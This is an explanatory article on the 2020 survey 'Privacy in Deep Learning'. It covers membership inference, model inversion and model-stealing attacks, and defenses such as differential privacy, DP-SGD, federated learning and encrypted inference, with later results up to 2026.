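# "Privacy in Deep Learning: A Survey" (Mireshghallah et al., 2020)

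## The survey and how it classifies privacy threats

*Privacy in Deep Learning* (2020) surveys how deep learning systems leak private data and the methods that limit the leaks. Deep learning trains neural networks of many layers on large collections of examples, which often include medical records, photographs or private messages. The survey has six authors: Fatemehsadat Mireshghallah, Mohammadkazem Taram and Hadi Esmaeilzadeh of the University of California San Diego, and Praneeth Vepakomma, Abhishek Singh and Ramesh Raskar of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Mireshghallah now goes by Niloofar, the name on her later papers. They posted the survey on the preprint server arXiv on 25 April 2020 and revised it four times, the last time on 7 November 2020. It seems never to have had a journal or conference version, since its preprint record lists none.

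*Privacy in Deep Learning: A Survey* first reviews the threats, then the defenses, which it sorts by the stage they protect: collecting the data, training the model, or using the trained model. It ends by arguing that research had neglected the last of these stages. The survey leaves out adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training set. These attacks are commonly separated from attacks on privacy. *A Survey of Privacy Attacks in Machine Learning* (Rigaki and Garcia, 2020), for example, places both among attacks on a system's integrity or availability, and treats attacks on privacy and confidentiality as a separate kind.

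A neural network computes an output from an input using a large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters, example by example, to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's output is from the right answer. After training, the parameters stay fixed and people run the model on new inputs. Practitioners call this "inference", so the survey uses the term "inference phase" for this stage. In an inference attack, however, an attacker deduces hidden information from a model's outputs or parameters. The two senses are easy to confuse because attackers often work during the inference phase to learn about the training data.

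### Direct exposure

Mireshghallah and colleagues use the term "direct exposure" for threats in which someone can read the data itself. The organization that holds the data may suffer a breach or have a dishonest employee. Someone may eavesdrop on the link between a user's device and the server, or the user may have reason to distrust the cloud company that runs the model. An audit of a system would sensibly begin with these threats.

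In a commercial machine learning service, a customer uploads a dataset, the provider trains a model on it, and the customer then sends queries to that model over the internet. The provider therefore has access to both the training records and every query. Encrypting the connection protects this data from eavesdroppers but not from the provider, who decrypts it to compute on it. Training data and queries can also put different people at risk. For example, a hospital's training records come from past patients, while a query contains a new patient's data.

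### Indirect exposure and the attacker's access

Even if the storage, the link and the cloud are all trustworthy, an attacker who never sees the data may still infer some of it from the model. The survey calls this indirect exposure. How much the attacker can infer depends on their access to the model. Black-box access only lets them send inputs and read outputs, while white-box access shows them the architecture and every parameter. Black-box access also varies, since some services return only a label ("cat") and others return confidence scores, a probability for each possible label (cat 0.93, dog 0.05 and so on).

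Mireshghallah and colleagues distinguish five classes of indirect exposure. The right-hand column below adds who stands to lose.

| Class | What the attacker works out | Who stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a given record was in the training data | The person behind the record |
| Model inversion | A hidden attribute of an input, or the typical features of a class | Anyone the model describes, inside the training data or not |
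| Hyperparameter inference | Design choices, such as the number of layers | The model's owner |
| Parameter inference | The numbers that training produced | The model's owner |
| Property inference | A fact about the training set as a whole | Whoever supplied the data |

### Membership inference

Learning that a record was in a training set can reveal sensitive information, even though the attacker must already have the record. If researchers trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, for example, membership reveals the diagnosis. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gave this attack its standard form. Models tend to behave differently on records from their training set than on new ones, and the attack trains a second model to spot the difference.

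1. The attacker trains several "shadow models" that imitate the target, ideally on the same commercial service. The data for them can come from population statistics, from a noisy copy of similar data, or from the target itself: the attacker varies random records until the target classifies them with high confidence, and keeps those.
2. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and marks the outputs "in", then with an equal number of other records and marks those outputs "out". For the shadow models, unlike the target, the attacker has the right answers.
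3. On these marked outputs the attacker trains an attack model, one for each class, which takes a list of confidence scores and predicts "in" or "out".
4. The attacker sends the record of interest to the target and passes the resulting scores to the attack model.

Random guessing would be right half the time. Against models trained on 10,000 shopping records, Shokri and colleagues reached a median accuracy of 94% on Google's service and 74% on Amazon's, and still 90% on Google's with wholly synthetic shadow data. On Texas hospital discharge records they exceeded 70%. Some of their targets were poor models, though. Their image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two benchmarks of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, got only 60% and 20% of unseen images right even with the largest training sets. This is a sign of heavy overfitting (doing much better on the training data than on new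 data), which this attack exploits.

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, showed that an attack that needs far less computation does nearly as well on the same measure. Their attacker sends the record to the model once, computes the loss from the answer, and labels the record a member if that loss is lower than the model's average loss on its training data. On CIFAR-10, 69% of the records labeled as members were members, compared with 72 to 74% for the shadow-model attack. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 87% and more than 99%. Both attacks identified over 99% of the true members. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that models learn with little overfitting, neither attack did much better than random guessing.

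Yeom and colleagues also proved a link to overfitting. They define an attacker's advantage as the share of members it correctly identifies minus the share of non-members it mistakes for members. If an attacker calls a record a member when the model classifies it correctly and a non-member otherwise, its advantage equals the gap between the model's accuracy on training data and on new data. For example, if a classifier is right on all its training records and on 90% of others, this attacker labels every member and 90% of non-members as members, which gives it an advantage of 0.1. Overfitting is therefore sufficient for a leak but not necessary, because they also built a malicious training procedure that hides membership information in the model's answers to secret queries while the model performs normally on everything else.

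An example with invented numbers shows how a single threshold can misclassify records. Suppose the threshold is the average training loss, 0.2. With the usual cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the model's confidence in the right label, this corresponds to a confidence of about 82%. The attacker calls a record with a loss of 0.05 (95% confidence) a member and one with a loss of 0.9 (41%) a non-member. Both guesses could be wrong. The first record may be a sharp, ordinary photograph of a ship that the model never trained on but that any competent model would recognize. The second may be an odd, blurred picture from the training set, on which the loss would have been 3 (5% confidence) had the model not trained on it. The drop from 3 to 0.9 is the sign of membership, but the attacker misses it by comparing every record's loss with the same threshold.

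*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) tested the loss-threshold attack on a CIFAR-10 model with 92% test accuracy. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attacker should be most confident are members. On the 1% with the highest loss, it was right every time. The attack is therefore good at identifying images that were not in the training set, but attackers rarely want that information.

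Their remedy, the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA, returns to shadow models but asks about one record at a time. The attacker trains many models, half with the record and half without it, and compares the target's loss on the record with both groups:

Λ = p(observed loss | trained with the record) / p(observed loss | trained without it)

To estimate the two probabilities from a modest number of models, the attacker converts each confidence p into log(p/(1 − p)), which roughly follows a bell curve, and fits one such curve to each group. The ship photograph has a loss near 0.05 in both groups, so Λ is near 1 and the attacker learns nothing. For the blurred picture, the losses cluster around 0.9 in one group and 3 in the other, so an observed loss of 0.9 makes Λ large.

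Carlini and colleagues argue that attacks should be judged by how many training-set members they identify while making almost no false accusations, since exposing even a few people with certainty does real harm. At one false accusation per thousand non-members, their attack, LiRA, found 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100 using 256 shadow models. The method of Shokri and colleagues found 0.3% and 1.6%, and the loss threshold found essentially none. These results, published after the survey, show that the attacks known in 2020 were worse at identifying individuals than their overall accuracy suggested, and that models that had withstood them were not necessarily safe.

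The criticism still applies. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) repeats it for attacks without per-record calibration, and *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) still ranks LiRA as the state of the art, provided the attacker can train enough shadow models. That condition is hard to meet outside the laboratory. Domingo-Ferrer (2025) goes further in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, arguing that most membership, property and reconstruction attacks seem less effective in the real world than the literature first suggests.

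### Model inversion

Model inversion attacks infer the missing part of a record, whereas membership inference attackers have the whole record and want to know whether it was in the model's training data. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz et al., 2014) is the standard example of model inversion. It studies warfarin, a drug against blood clots whose proper dose differs up to tenfold between patients, partly because of two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. Medical researchers had built a linear formula that predicts the dose from a patient's genes, age, height, weight and other data. The attack uses this formula in reverse to infer a patient's genes from the dose and the other data.

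Their attacker can query the formula and knows the patient's actual stable dose, some background such as age and race, the frequency of each attribute in the population, and the formula's typical error. For each possible variant of the gene, the attacker lists every patient record that fits the known facts and uses the formula to predict a dose for each. The attacker weights each record by the probability of the real dose given the predicted one, multiplied by the population frequencies of the record's attributes. The attacker then adds up the weights for each variant and picks the variant with the largest total.

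For VKORC1, always guessing the most common variant is right 36% of the time. Inversion did up to 22 percentage points better and came within about 5 points of a model trained specifically to predict the gene. For CYP2C9, the same guessing strategy is right 75% of the time, and neither inversion nor the purpose-built model did better. Inversion failed there because the formula barely contains the relationship that the attack tries to recover.

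Whether this counts as a leak of training data is disputed. Shokri and colleagues object that the link between dose and gene is a fact about human beings, which holds even for patients who were never in the dataset and which the maker of an accurate model cannot hide. The Warfarin figures mostly support this. Accuracy on VKORC1 was only 3 points higher for patients in the training data than for others, so most of the gain would have applied to anyone. Yeom and colleagues therefore count only the difference between training members and the general population as the model's leak. The objection addresses who is responsible better than who is harmed, since an insurer who deduces a patient's genotype can harm that patient even if they were not in the study.

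### Stealing the model

Hyperparameter and parameter inference attacks target the model itself. Hyperparameters are settings that determine what kind of model results from training, such as the number of layers or the strength of regularization, a penalty that discourages overfitting. Parameters are the values learned during training.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that parameters can be almost embarrassingly easy to recover. A logistic regression, a simple classifier, takes an input x with d features and returns the confidence

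p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where the d weights w and the constant β are secret. Rearranged, this is log(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + β, an ordinary linear equation. Each query supplies one equation, and d + 1 queries suffice for the d + 1 unknowns. Take an invented model with two features. The input (0, 0) returns 0.269, whose log-odds are −1, so β = −1. The input (1, 0) returns 0.731, with log-odds of 1, so the first weight is 2. The input (0, 1) returns 0.119, with log-odds of −2, so the second weight is −1. Three questions have bought the whole model.

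Tramèr and colleagues exactly copied a digit classifier of their own that ran on Amazon's service, using 650 queries in 70 seconds. Equations of this kind also work on neural networks, but not on decision trees. For those, they used a search that took between 1,150 and 4,013 queries on the service BigML. The obvious countermeasure is to return labels without confidence scores. Without the scores, they needed up to 100 times as many queries, but still obtained copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs.

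Model theft harms the company that owns the model, so its connection to privacy is not obvious. Rigaki and Garcia concede that it is strictly an attack on confidentiality and include it partly because the literature usually does. Tramèr and colleagues give a better reason, which is that many attacks on training data work better with white-box access, and a stolen copy provides it. Some models, such as kernel logistic regression, also store training records in their parameters, so copying the model reveals information about individual records.

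### Where the classes blur

The last class, property inference, fits its contents least well. The attacker looks for a fact about the training set as a whole, rather than any single record, that the model's makers never meant to publish. Carlini and colleagues cite a classifier trained on the logs of bitcoin-mining machines, from which an attacker could tell whether the machines had been patched against Meltdown and Spectre, two serious processor flaws.

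Mireshghallah and colleagues also classify "The Secret Sharer" as property inference. In that earlier study, Nicholas Carlini and others planted random sequences in training text and measured how strongly the model had memorized them. A planted sequence is a particular item in the data, not a general property of it. If "this text contains that sequence" counted as a property of the dataset, so would "this dataset contains that patient," and membership inference would become a form of property inference. The scheme has no class for memorization or for the attack that exploits it, extracting training examples word for word. A year later, Carlini and colleagues treated training data extraction as its own type of attack, separate from both model inversion and property inference. The gap matters little for classifiers that return ten probabilities but a good deal for models that produce text.

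The survey's summary table of attacks has slips that can mislead anyone who consults it without the text:

- The text treats the theft of a network's architecture and of its regularization settings as hyperparameter attacks. The table marks the two studies in question, "Cache Telepathy" and "Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning", as parameter inference. For an auditor the distinction has consequences, because the attacker in "Cache Telepathy" watches the processor cache of a shared machine, and a limit on queries would not help.
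- "MIA" stands for model inversion attack in the table. Most of the field, Carlini and colleagues included, uses it for membership inference.
- The attack of Tramèr and colleagues appears in the table as needing only labels, while the text has it requiring confidence scores. Each is true of part of their work: solving equations takes scores, and the slower attacks take labels.
- Mireshghallah and colleagues describe the loss-threshold attack as white-box, and Yeom and colleagues state that it assumes black-box access. The attacker does need one figure that no query returns, the average training loss, but developers often publish it.

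None of this undoes the broad division, though it does mean that the access an attack requires is better checked in the original paper.

Rigaki and Garcia's survey, also from 2020, is the better guide to the attacks alone. They analyze more than 40 papers from 2014 to 2020, describe how they searched for them, and classify attacks by what the adversary knows and which asset is under attack. Model extraction is one class in their scheme, which avoids the confusion over hyperparameters. They also have a class for reconstruction, the recovery of training data, where a study of memorization fits better. They cover defenses more briefly, attack by attack. Mireshghallah and colleagues organize defenses by the stage at which a developer would have to apply them, which is more useful for someone building a system.

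## Protecting the data a model is trained on

A hospital or company that deletes the names from sensitive records before sharing them, or training a model on them, may still expose the people they describe. *Privacy in Deep Learning* begins with examples of this. The best known is the Netflix Prize, a contest for which Netflix released film ratings by 500,000 subscribers without their names. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed how to identify subscribers by matching these ratings with public ones on the Internet Movie Database. Few people have rated the same dozen films, so a handful of public ratings can be enough to find one subscriber's record, which reveals everything else that person rated.

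A stricter method, k-anonymity, is meant to eliminate such unique rows. The publisher decides which attributes an outsider might know, such as age, sex and postcode, and coarsens them until at least k people share each combination in the table. This works when there are few attributes. Three attributes with four possible values each give 64 combinations, or an average of about 7,800 people per combination in a table of 500,000. Ten such attributes give over a million combinations, more than there are people in the table. A table of film ratings has one attribute per film, and coarsening the ratings until rows match would remove most of the detail that made the table worth publishing. k-anonymity also doesn't protect a diagnosis that all k matching people share, because the attacker learns it without knowing which row is whose.

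### Differential privacy

With k-anonymity, the publisher has to guess what an attacker already knows. Differential privacy (DP) avoids the guess by limiting how much any one record can affect what comes out. A randomized procedure A is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any output t,

P[A(D) = t] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) = t].

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. At ε = 0.5, one person's record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most 1.65.

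Suppose a hospital wants to publish how many of its patients have diabetes. Adding or removing one patient changes this count by at most 1, and this maximum change is called the count's sensitivity. The Laplace mechanism adds random noise from a distribution with a sharp central peak and a scale equal to the sensitivity divided by ε. For ε = 0.5, the scale is 1/0.5 = 2. If the true count is 130, the published figure will be within 6 of it about 95% of the time. The probability density of the noise falls by a factor of e^0.5 for each step of 1 away from the peak. Removing a patient with diabetes moves the peak from 130 to 129, which changes the probability density of any published figure by at most that factor, as ε-differential privacy requires.

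Under the basic composition rule, the ε values of separate queries add up, so two queries at ε = 0.5 each give a total of ε = 1. The rule is needed because noise averages out. Someone who asked for the same count 100 times, with fresh noise each time, could average the answers and get within a fraction of one patient of the true count, but the total would then be ε = 50. The hospital therefore sets a total privacy budget and stops answering when it runs out.

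Deep learning mostly uses a looser version, (ε, δ)-DP, which adds a small δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) describes δ as the probability that the guarantee may fail. It also restates the guarantee as a limit on an attacker's error rates, which helps in judging whether a given ε is small. An attacker who wrongly labels a share f of non-members as members can correctly identify at most a share e^ε·f + δ of the members. If the attacker mislabels one in a thousand non-members, ε = 2 therefore caps the share of members identified at about 0.74%, compared with the 8.4% that LiRA identified in unprotected CIFAR-10 models. Above ε ≈ 6.9, the cap passes 100%, and the guarantee rules out practically nothing at that error rate. Real attacks may identify far fewer members than the cap allows, but this doesn't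 prove that other attacks would also fall short of it.

The hospital in this example sees the true records. In the local model of DP, people randomize their own data before anyone collects it. With randomized response, for example, each person secretly tosses a coin, answers a yes-or-no question truthfully on heads, and on tails tosses again to choose the answer at random. A person therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4 if that is the true answer and 1/4 if it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. About half the people answer truthfully, and random "yes" answers make up about a quarter of all responses, so the analyst estimates the true share of "yes" answers by subtracting 0.25 from the observed share and doubling the result.

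Google's RAPPOR uses this approach to collect usage statistics from the Chrome browser, but it makes the results less accurate. Among 10,000 people, a count from randomized response is typically off by about 87, whereas a count from a trusted hospital using the Laplace mechanism at the same ε would be off by about 1.

### Adding noise to training

Mireshghallah and colleagues list five places where noise can be added when training a model: the inputs, the labels, the loss function, the gradients and the final parameters. (A gradient measures how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly.) Adding noise to the inputs amounts to training on a sanitized dataset. PATE adds noise to the labels by having "teacher" models, trained on separate parts of the private data, take a noisy vote on labels for a new model.

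Adding noise to the loss function or the finished parameters is difficult because the amount needed depends on sensitivity, which is how much one record can change the result. Logistic regression has a convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and it is possible to prove how far one record can shift that point. With n records and regularization strength λ, the required noise has a scale of 2/(nε) in the loss function or 2/(nλε) in the parameters. For 10,000 records, ε = 0.5 and λ = 0.01, these are 0.0004 and 0.04. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so removing one record might lead training to quite different parameters, and a useful bound is hard to find. Some researchers replaced the loss with a convex approximation, which limited what the network could learn.

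Gradients have no natural bound either, but a developer can impose one by shrinking any that are too long. This is why deep learning settled on them. The standard algorithm is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, from Abadi, Chu and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random batch, giving every record the same small chance of inclusion.
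2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch. Ordinary training needs only their average, which is much cheaper.
3. Clip each gradient: if its length exceeds a bound S, shrink it to length S and keep its direction.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation z·S, and divide by the expected batch size. The number z is the noise multiplier.
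5. Update the parameters with the result.
6. Add the step's privacy cost to the running total.

Suppose the clipping threshold S is 1 and the model has two parameters. A record with gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, is scaled down to (0.6, 0.8), while a record with gradient (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5, stays as it is. They sum to (0.9, 1.2). With a noise multiplier z of 0.8, the noise added to each number has a standard deviation of 0.8, almost as large as the sum itself. If the batch held 128 such pairs, the sum would be about (115, 154) and the noise would have the same standard deviation, so private training works better with very large batches.

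Training takes thousands of steps, and each one uses some of the privacy budget. General composition rules must hold for any kind of noise, so they overstate the total for Gaussian noise, where a large leak at any one step is rare. The moments accountant of Abadi and colleagues treats the privacy loss at each step as a random quantity and tracks its moments, which describe how often large values occur. The logarithms of these moments add up from step to step, and the accountant converts the total into ε and δ at the end. It also includes the privacy gained by choosing batches at random. The result is a tighter bound for the same model and noise. In an example with z = 4, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 1% of the records in each batch, Abadi and colleagues got ε = 1.26 after 100 passes through the data, while the best general rule gave 9.34. After 400 passes, the figures were 2.55 and 24.22.

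Adding noise does not always provide a meaningful privacy guarantee. Mireshghallah and colleagues note that an earlier method of distributed training needed an ε proportional to the number of parameters, which can reach a couple of million. An ε that large sets effectively no limit on what can leak.

### Who loses accuracy

Clipping and noise make models less accurate, and accuracy drops more for some groups than for others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, cut the number of 8s in the MNIST digits from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits at about 6,000 each. A model trained without differential privacy recognized 97% of 8s and 99% of 2s. With DP-SGD at ε = 6.23, accuracy fell to 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s.

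In follow-up tests, accuracy on 8s was 93% with either clipping or noise alone. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so their gradients had to be large for the model to learn the class. When both were used, clipping cut these gradients to the same length as all the others, and the noise then obscured what was left. Longer training used up more of the privacy budget without closing the accuracy gap. Oversampling the rare class, a common remedy, breaks the sensitivity bound that DP-SGD relies on.

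Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found similar losses for darker-skinned faces in gender classification and for tweets in African-American English. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that accuracy dropped by 68 percentage points for a rare image class and 7 for common ones, but on the Adult and Dutch datasets the minority group did not always lose more. A group's loss depends on both its size and the complexity of its data. Still, some conflict between privacy and accuracy for small groups seems unavoidable, since DP limits what a model can learn from any one person and a very small group has only a few people.

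### Federated learning

DP-SGD in its basic form needs one party to hold all the records. Federated learning, which Google introduced around 2016, keeps the records on users' devices. A server sends the current model to a group of phones. Each phone trains it briefly on its own data and returns the change in the parameters, and the server averages these changes to update the model. Google trains language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard, this way.

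An update can reveal the data it was computed from, even if that data never leaves the phone. Suppose a logistic regression returns confidence p for a single record x with label y, either 0 or 1. The gradient for its weights is (p − y)·x, and the gradient for its constant term is p − y. If a phone sends both, the server can recover x by dividing the first by the second. Updates that combine many records are harder to decode, but *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that a dishonest provider could still infer private details from individual updates.

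Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. In a simple version, each pair of phones agrees on a random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks random, but the random numbers cancel in the sum, so the server can recover only that sum. This protects the updates if the server follows the protocol, but a malicious server could fill the group with fake phones, subtract their known updates from the sum and recover the one real phone's update. A model trained this way or on encrypted data may still memorize somebody's messages, so both methods also need differential privacy.

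By 2024, Google had used federated learning with DP for more than thirty Gboard language models, with ε from 0.994 to 13.69 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. These guarantees depend on Google's server adding the noise, which users could not check. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes a system that addresses this by giving up federated learning's original idea of keeping data on the phone. Phones upload their training data in encrypted form, and only isolated server hardware running a publicly logged program can decrypt it. Outsiders can inspect the program and check that it adds the noise.

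An English model trained this way matched the previous one on typing speed with about a third of the privacy budget, 0.215 instead of 0.641. These figures are in zCDP, another measure of privacy loss, which grows roughly with the square of ε. The standard conversion at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ gives an ε of about 4.7 instead of 8.3, a more modest gain. Users must also trust the hardware, which has known weaknesses. The largest models trained on the system so far have 10 million parameters.

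### Private language models in 2025 and 2026

As of November 2026, the largest language model trained from scratch with DP appears to be Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025 with 1 billion parameters. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report training it with DP-SGD on batches of about 518,000 sequences, with a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. They detected no memorization when they prompted it with the openings of roughly a million training passages, while every ordinary Gemma model they tested showed some.

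The guarantee protects a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), not a person. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in Google's announcement of VaultGemma, explain that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can learn one that occurs in many. Someone whose address appears on twenty web pages therefore has much weaker protection. A single document could also enter the training data up to seven times, and each copy counted separately, so ε for seven copies together rises to as much as 14. Sinha and McKenna say that protecting whole users would be better where data clearly belong to particular users, though whether any such unit suits natural language is disputed.

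VaultGemma's scores are far below those of Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and closer to those of GPT-2, from 2019:

| Benchmark (score in %) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, factual recall | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The gap is widest and most harmful on factual recall. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which is twice VaultGemma's size but was trained on the same data mixture. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although the Wikipedia articles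 did not exist when it was trained. VaultGemma often invented facts instead of leaving out those it had failed to learn.

A less demanding option is to train a model normally and apply DP only during fine-tuning, when the model is trained further on private records. This doesn't protect people in the original training data, but it can protect the new records well. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data and then prompted four models with the text that preceded them. After ordinary fine-tuning, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B revealed at least half of the items that had been repeated ten times. With clipping but no noise, they still revealed that many, but only after 50 repetitions for LLaMA and 20 for Gemma. With DP-SGD at ε = 5, none of the four models revealed any planted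 items, even after 50 repetitions. This is better than the theory guarantees, because ε = 5 applies to one training example and 50 copies would raise ε to as much as 250. A stronger attack than those Noor and colleagues tried might therefore recover some of the repeated items.

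## Protecting what users send to a trained model

DP-SGD and federated learning protect the people whose data is in a training set, but they don't protect a patient who later sends a scan to the trained model. The main finding of *Privacy in Deep Learning* is that researchers had neglected the privacy of data sent to trained models. Mireshghallah and her co-authors write in the introduction that "only a handful of works" protect the inference phase.

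The survey's tables better support the narrower claim in *Not All Features Are Equal* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2021) that only a handful of studies had protected predictions by adding noise. The tables list 21 methods for private inference, which is more than a handful, though fewer than the 30 for private training. Fifteen of the 21 use encryption, compared with about a dozen of the training methods, so cryptographers had, if anything, paid more attention to inference. The other six add noise to the user's data or remove parts of it.

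The counts are weak evidence because the tables cover "some notable" methods and the survey describes no search procedure. Another selection could widen the gap or close it. The claim had also appeared a month before the survey in *Shredder* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2020), which said that the privacy of people who use online models had received "scant attention".

Some of the survey's authors also had a stake in the claim that this problem is neglected. Two of the five obfuscation methods in the table, Shredder and Cloak, are Mireshghallah's. She and Esmaeilzadeh filed a provisional patent application on 6 March 2020, seven weeks before the survey appeared, and the patent office granted the patent, *Methods of providing data privacy for neural network based inference* (Mireshghallah and Esmaeilzadeh, 2022), to the University of California. Mireshghallah writes in her research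 statement, *Privacy, Copyright and Data Integrity*, that the startup Protopia AI grew out of this patent. This stake doesn't make the claim false, since people who think a problem is neglected have good reason to work on it, but it does mean the claim needs support from a systematic count by someone else, which the survey lacks.

### Computing on encrypted data

With homomorphic encryption (HE), the server computes on a user's encrypted query without decrypting it and returns an encrypted answer that only the user can read. RSA, a widely used cipher, shows how this is possible. In its simplest form, which is too weak for real use, it encrypts a number m as m^e, keeping only the remainder after division by a large number. Multiplying the encryptions of 2 and 3 gives 2^e · 3^e = 6^e, which is the encryption of 6.

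RSA allows only multiplication of encrypted numbers. Fully homomorphic encryption also allows addition, but it has a drawback, which Mann, Weinert and colleagues explain in *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*. Each encrypted number contains a little random noise, which the encryption needs to be secure. Every operation increases the noise, and if it grows too large, the user decrypts a wrong answer. A procedure called bootstrapping resets the noise by running the decryption under encryption, but it is slow. Developers who know the network in advance can avoid bootstrapping by choosing encryption parameters that leave enough room for the noise.

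Addition and multiplication are enough for a network's linear layers, which compute weighted sums. Between these layers, networks apply non-linear functions such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. Additions and multiplications can only produce polynomials, and ReLU is not a polynomial. CryptoNets, one of the first systems for HE inference, replaces ReLU with the square function. This substitution changes what the network computes and suits only fairly shallow networks. CryptoNets can process many queries together efficiently, but a single query takes a long time.

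Secure multi-party computation (SMC) divides the work among parties who never see each other's data. One technique is to split each secret into random shares. A user might split 7 into 52 and −45 and give one share to each of two servers. (Real systems use remainders here as well, so that a single share reveals nothing.) To triple the secret, each server triples its own share, and the results, 156 and −135, add up to 21. Multiplying two secrets x and y takes more work. The servers need shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product c, all prepared in advance. They reveal x − a and y − b to each other, which gives nothing away because a and b are random, and then use the identity

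xy = c + (x − a)·b + (y − b)·a + (x − a)(y − b).

Each server can now compute its share of xy from what it has. Each multiplication requires communication and a fresh set of random numbers. If the servers pool their shares, they can recover the secret values.

For non-linear functions, two parties can use a garbled circuit. One party writes the function as a circuit of simple logic gates and encrypts each gate's table of possible inputs and outputs. The other evaluates the circuit without learning what the values mean. ReLU is easy to express this way because it only requires checking a number's sign. GAZELLE uses HE for the linear layers and garbled circuits for the rest, and according to the survey it is three orders of magnitude faster than CryptoNets. But the user's device has to stay online and exchange messages at every layer. These exchanges also reveal the number and types of layers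 to the user, as Mann and colleagues point out.

Encrypted inference remained slow. The survey describes homomorphic encryption as at least two orders of magnitude slower than ordinary execution, and Mireshghallah and colleagues report larger slowdowns for most of the systems they compare in their paper on Cloak. GAZELLE took 82 seconds to classify an image with a 32-layer network that needs 0.011 seconds on an ordinary graphics processor, a slowdown of 7,454 times. DELPHI, from 2020, took 3.5 seconds on the same network, a slowdown of 318 times. These comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival method, but even 3.5 seconds is too slow for a home camera that must respond at once.

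The same techniques can protect training. Graepel and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers under HE, and SecureML trains neural networks on data shared between two servers. But training repeats its computations over a whole dataset many times, so a several-hundredfold slowdown is a much bigger problem for training than for a single query. "Privacy in Deep Learning: A Survey" suggests this is one reason researchers mostly chose DP for training and encryption for inference.

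Encryption hides the query from the server but does not stop the user from attacking the model, because the user still receives the answer. Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025 SIGuard Guarding Secure Inference with Post Data Privacy* (2026) summarizes experiments in which membership inference worked about as well with encrypted inference as without it. The proposed remedy, SIGuard, adds noise to the encrypted predictions before the user can decrypt them. A hospital therefore needs encryption to protect new patients' queries and a separate defense to protect past patients whose records trained the model.

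### Worst-case noise

A user's device could instead apply DP to the query before sending it. This is harder than using DP in training, where noise partly averages out over thousands of records and the model needs to learn only what they have in common. A query contains only one record, and the noise has to make any two possible inputs hard to tell apart, including inputs that should produce different outputs.

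Suppose a device sends 1,000 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Two inputs could differ by 1 in every number, so the sensitivity is 1,000. At ε = 1, the Laplace mechanism adds noise with a scale of 1,000 to each number, so a model trained on clean data could not use the result. Noise with a scale of 1 would preserve more of the signal but raise the total ε to 1,000.

Arden, the only DP method in the survey's inference table, is designed to limit this damage. The phone runs the first layers of the network, sets some of the values to zero, adds noise and sends the result to the cloud, which runs the remaining layers. Arden bounds the sensitivity by clipping values to the largest one that any training record produced. The provider must also retrain the whole network with noise so that the network learns to tolerate it. More recently, *Inference Privacy* (2024) defined a DP-like guarantee for queries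 and proved that later computation cannot weaken it and that several private steps on the same input remain private together.

### Removing what the task does not need

The survey calls DP "context-free" because it is based on worst-case assumptions about the data and the attacker. "Context-aware" methods use knowledge of the data and the task to decide what to hide. Smile detection relies on the mouth, for example, so a context-aware method can obscure the hair and the background. These methods usually preserve more accuracy than DP, but their protection depends on their assumptions being correct.

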